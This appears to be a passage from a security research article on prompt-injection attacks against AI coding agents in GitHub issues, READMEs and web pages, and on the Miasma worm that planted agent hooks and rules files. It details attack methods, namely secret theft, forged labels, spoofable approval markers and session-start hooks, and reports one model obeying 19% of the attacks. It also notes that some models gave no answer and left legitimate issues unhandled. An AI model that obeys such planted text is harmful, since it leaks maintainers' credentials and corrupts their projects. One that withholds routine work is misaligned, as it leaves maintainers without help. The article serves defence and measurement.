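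One account wrote 11 of the 16 issues in the second group, all in its own repositories. The other five were more varied. In one, a user of a small Discord game asked for a new command through the game's bot, which files such requests as issues for a coding agent. The request included a secret award of a million points for that user.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 17 of those addressed a triage agent. Nineteen attacks were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow files.

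Some of these people were probably researchers or bounty hunters. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks because the services can receive real secrets, but left out clearly labelled tests that couldn't do harm. Blocking new accounts would have stopped very few of the attacks, since the median attacker's account was 2.8 years old.

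On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read it.

The count is a minimum. It excludes instructions in visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files, so it would have missed Khan's test issue for Cline, which had its instructions in the title. It also badly undercounts comments, because in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers' own collection recorded.

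READMEs contained even fewer attacks. Among the two million most-starred repositories, four had an attack in their README. There were only two distinct attacks, each appearing in a project and a renamed copy of it. One told agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation. A further 250,000 READMEs from new repositories contained no attacks.

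### Replaying the attacks

Finding an attack doesn't show that it worked on its target, so Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five current models to estimate whether it could work. Each model had a short prompt describing its job, such as labelling issues, and four fake tools, including a shell and a way to post comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls each model requested in its first response. They repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, to check whether the hidden text had caused the behaviour.

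| Model | Obeyed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer after the hidden text was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the attacker's instructions in 19% of the attacks, though only partly in one. In two attacks on OpenAI's Codex repository, it tried to run commands that would have printed the contents of its environment. In four other attacks, it applied the labels the attacker wanted. It complied with half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, perhaps because triage agents normally add labels. A wrong label does little harm unless the project uses it to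 decide what another agent may read or run.

This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which indirect attacks succeeded against Luna only 2.94% of the time. The replay and OpenAI's tests used different attacks and prompts, so both figures could be right. But maintainers often choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, and the replay suggests they should test the model on that job first.

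None of the 43 attacks succeeded against the other four models, but their true success rate could still be several per cent. Nobody revised the attacks when they failed, and in laboratory tests, attackers who adapted their methods have defeated defences that stopped fixed attacks. The researchers also didn't test any of Google's models, although five of the 43 attacks were in Google's repositories.

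Opus gave no answer in 22 runs and Sonnet in 16. This stopped the attack but left the issue without a label. If an agent reads whole threads, a stranger might be able to stop it from handling somebody else's bug report by adding a hidden comment. With the hidden text removed, Opus still gave no answer in six runs and Sonnet in four, apparently because of something in the visible text. Haiku often did better by labelling the issue and warning the maintainers that someone was targeting their project.

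### Hidden markers that anyone could copy

Most of the 2,281 findings were benign. About two thirds (1,519) came from projects coordinating their own agents. In 374, somebody steered what an agent wrote, often by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese. In another 345, a project restricted other people's agents, for instance by telling them not to edit the section of a pull request that a person should write.

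One project's agents use hidden comments to divide up work. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Other projects use hidden markers to route an issue to a particular agent or to record that a change is ready to merge. In the complete data for June to September, the rate of such markers rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. Five projects account for 56% of the markers.

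Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. If the agent or script that reads it doesn't check who posted it, a stranger could claim every issue and leave the real agents idle. The most worrying cases are 47 markers in ten projects that record an approval, a skipped check or a change that is ready to merge. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they didn't examine whether the software reading the markers checks who posted them. The weakness is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Projects could guard against it by checking who posted each marker, and by recording approvals with a label or status that only maintainers can set.

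Removing all HTML comments stopped every successful attack in the replay, but it would also disable the friendly markers. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend that the harness delete hidden text from outsiders and keep hidden text from the project's members and bots. GitHub's integrity filter also uses the author's status, but it withholds the whole issue. Nakibly and Babo's approach would still let the agent read the visible bug report.

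A simple author filter would delete any hidden instructions that a project includes in its pull request template for its AI reviewer, because GitHub copies the template into an outsider's pull request under the outsider's name. To avoid this, the harness could compare the text with the project's templates, as the researchers did, or the maintainers could move the instructions to the reviewer's own configuration.

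### The open web

Websites carry hidden instructions about as often as GitHub does, but for different reasons. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches partly by hand. This confirmed 12,075 injections, about 10 per million addresses, compared with 16 per million items on GitHub. Targeted searches of other sources brought the total to 15,387.

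More than half of these web injections were attempts to disrupt an AI system, typically by telling it to output random numbers. Others were meant to stop companies from reusing a site's content, to expose automated visitors or to promote a product. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a system prompt. On GitHub, 19 of 2,281 findings were attempts to obtain secrets, about ten times the share on the web. The difference makes sense because most web injections target programs that collect or summarise pages, while agents on GitHub often hold access tokens.

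The web injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when given plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% when given the page's HTML, which includes signs that a passage is hidden. Part of the difference arose because some HTML pages were too long for the models to process. Still, a harness that converts a page or an issue to plain text should delete the hidden passages or mark them, because the plain text won't otherwise show that they were hidden from human readers.

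Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods in published research. However, malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so this could mean many more cases or only a few. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

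### A worm that planted agent settings

These searches covered text that an agent might mistake for an instruction, but not the settings that a harness applies automatically. In June 2026, a *worm* (a program that spreads itself) called Miasma exploited those settings. It steals credentials from a developer's machine, including GitHub access tokens, and uses those tokens to add itself to other projects.

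SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm that altered five repositories belonging to one maintainer within 49 seconds. Each change added a malicious program and several ways to start it. Hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the program at the start of a session, a VS Code task would run it when a developer opened the folder, and a changed test command would run it with the project's tests. For Cursor's agent, the worm added a rules file that described running the program as a necessary part of setting up the project.

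Only the Cursor file relied on a model following its instructions, so better model training wouldn't have stopped the hooks or the editor task. Checking the author's status would also have helped little, because the worm used real contributors' tokens. If the tools had asked for new approval whenever a hook changed, as Codex does, developers who already trusted the project would have had a chance to notice the change.

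SafeDep found the Claude Code and Gemini CLI hooks in 123 repositories. The true number was probably higher, since GitHub's code search covers only each project's default branch. Two of the 123 belonged to Microsoft, including durabletask, a tool for running long jobs. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that the attacker added the files to durabletask using a contributor's account that had already been compromised in May, when somebody published malicious versions of the durabletask package. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attacker may have got in because nobody had fully replaced the account's credentials after the first attack.

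On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds. There is little public evidence for The Hacker News's (2026) claim that the attack had compromised all 73. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists the repositories, which include documentation for Windows drivers, and argues that GitHub chose them by organisation and owner. It also called the connection to Miasma circumstantial at the time, although SafeDep's and Kurmi's findings strengthen it considerably for durabletask. Microsoft said it had removed the repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and later told Expert Insights that it had restored all of them after review.

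The precautionary shutdown broke other companies' workflows, because one of the disabled repositories contained a component those workflows use to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected files.

It is unclear how many developers lost credentials by opening a project in a coding agent. SafeDep found an account with more than 200 public repositories of stolen data, but Miasma also spread through packages on npm, so the agents' settings may have caused only some of the thefts.

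Somebody published what appears to be the worm's source code, so other attackers can now reuse the method. SafeDep found that the code included tools for attacking package registries and workflows as well as agent settings. According to Dataminr, it could add hooks for 13 coding agents, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cline. Switching to a less popular agent would therefore offer little protection.

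### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

One attack in 3.3 million items is an average over all of GitHub, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last of these four attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. That is about one attack in 1,800 items, well over a thousand times the average. Counting from the first attack to the last exaggerates the rate somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

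Suppose a project receives four attacks and its agent obeys each one with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

This is about 57% at Luna's rate of 19%, and about 4% for a model that obeys 1% of attacks. These figures are rough because real attacks resemble one another, but they show that a popular project can't rely on attacks being rare if its triage agent uses a weak model.

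Attacks on prominent projects can also do more damage, because a stolen publishing token can affect everyone who installs the software, as the rogue release of Cline showed. An obscure project is much less likely to receive an issue written for its particular agent, but its obscurity gives it less protection from a worm like Miasma, which adds itself to whatever a stolen token can change. One of the five repositories Miasma altered in those 49 seconds had three stars.
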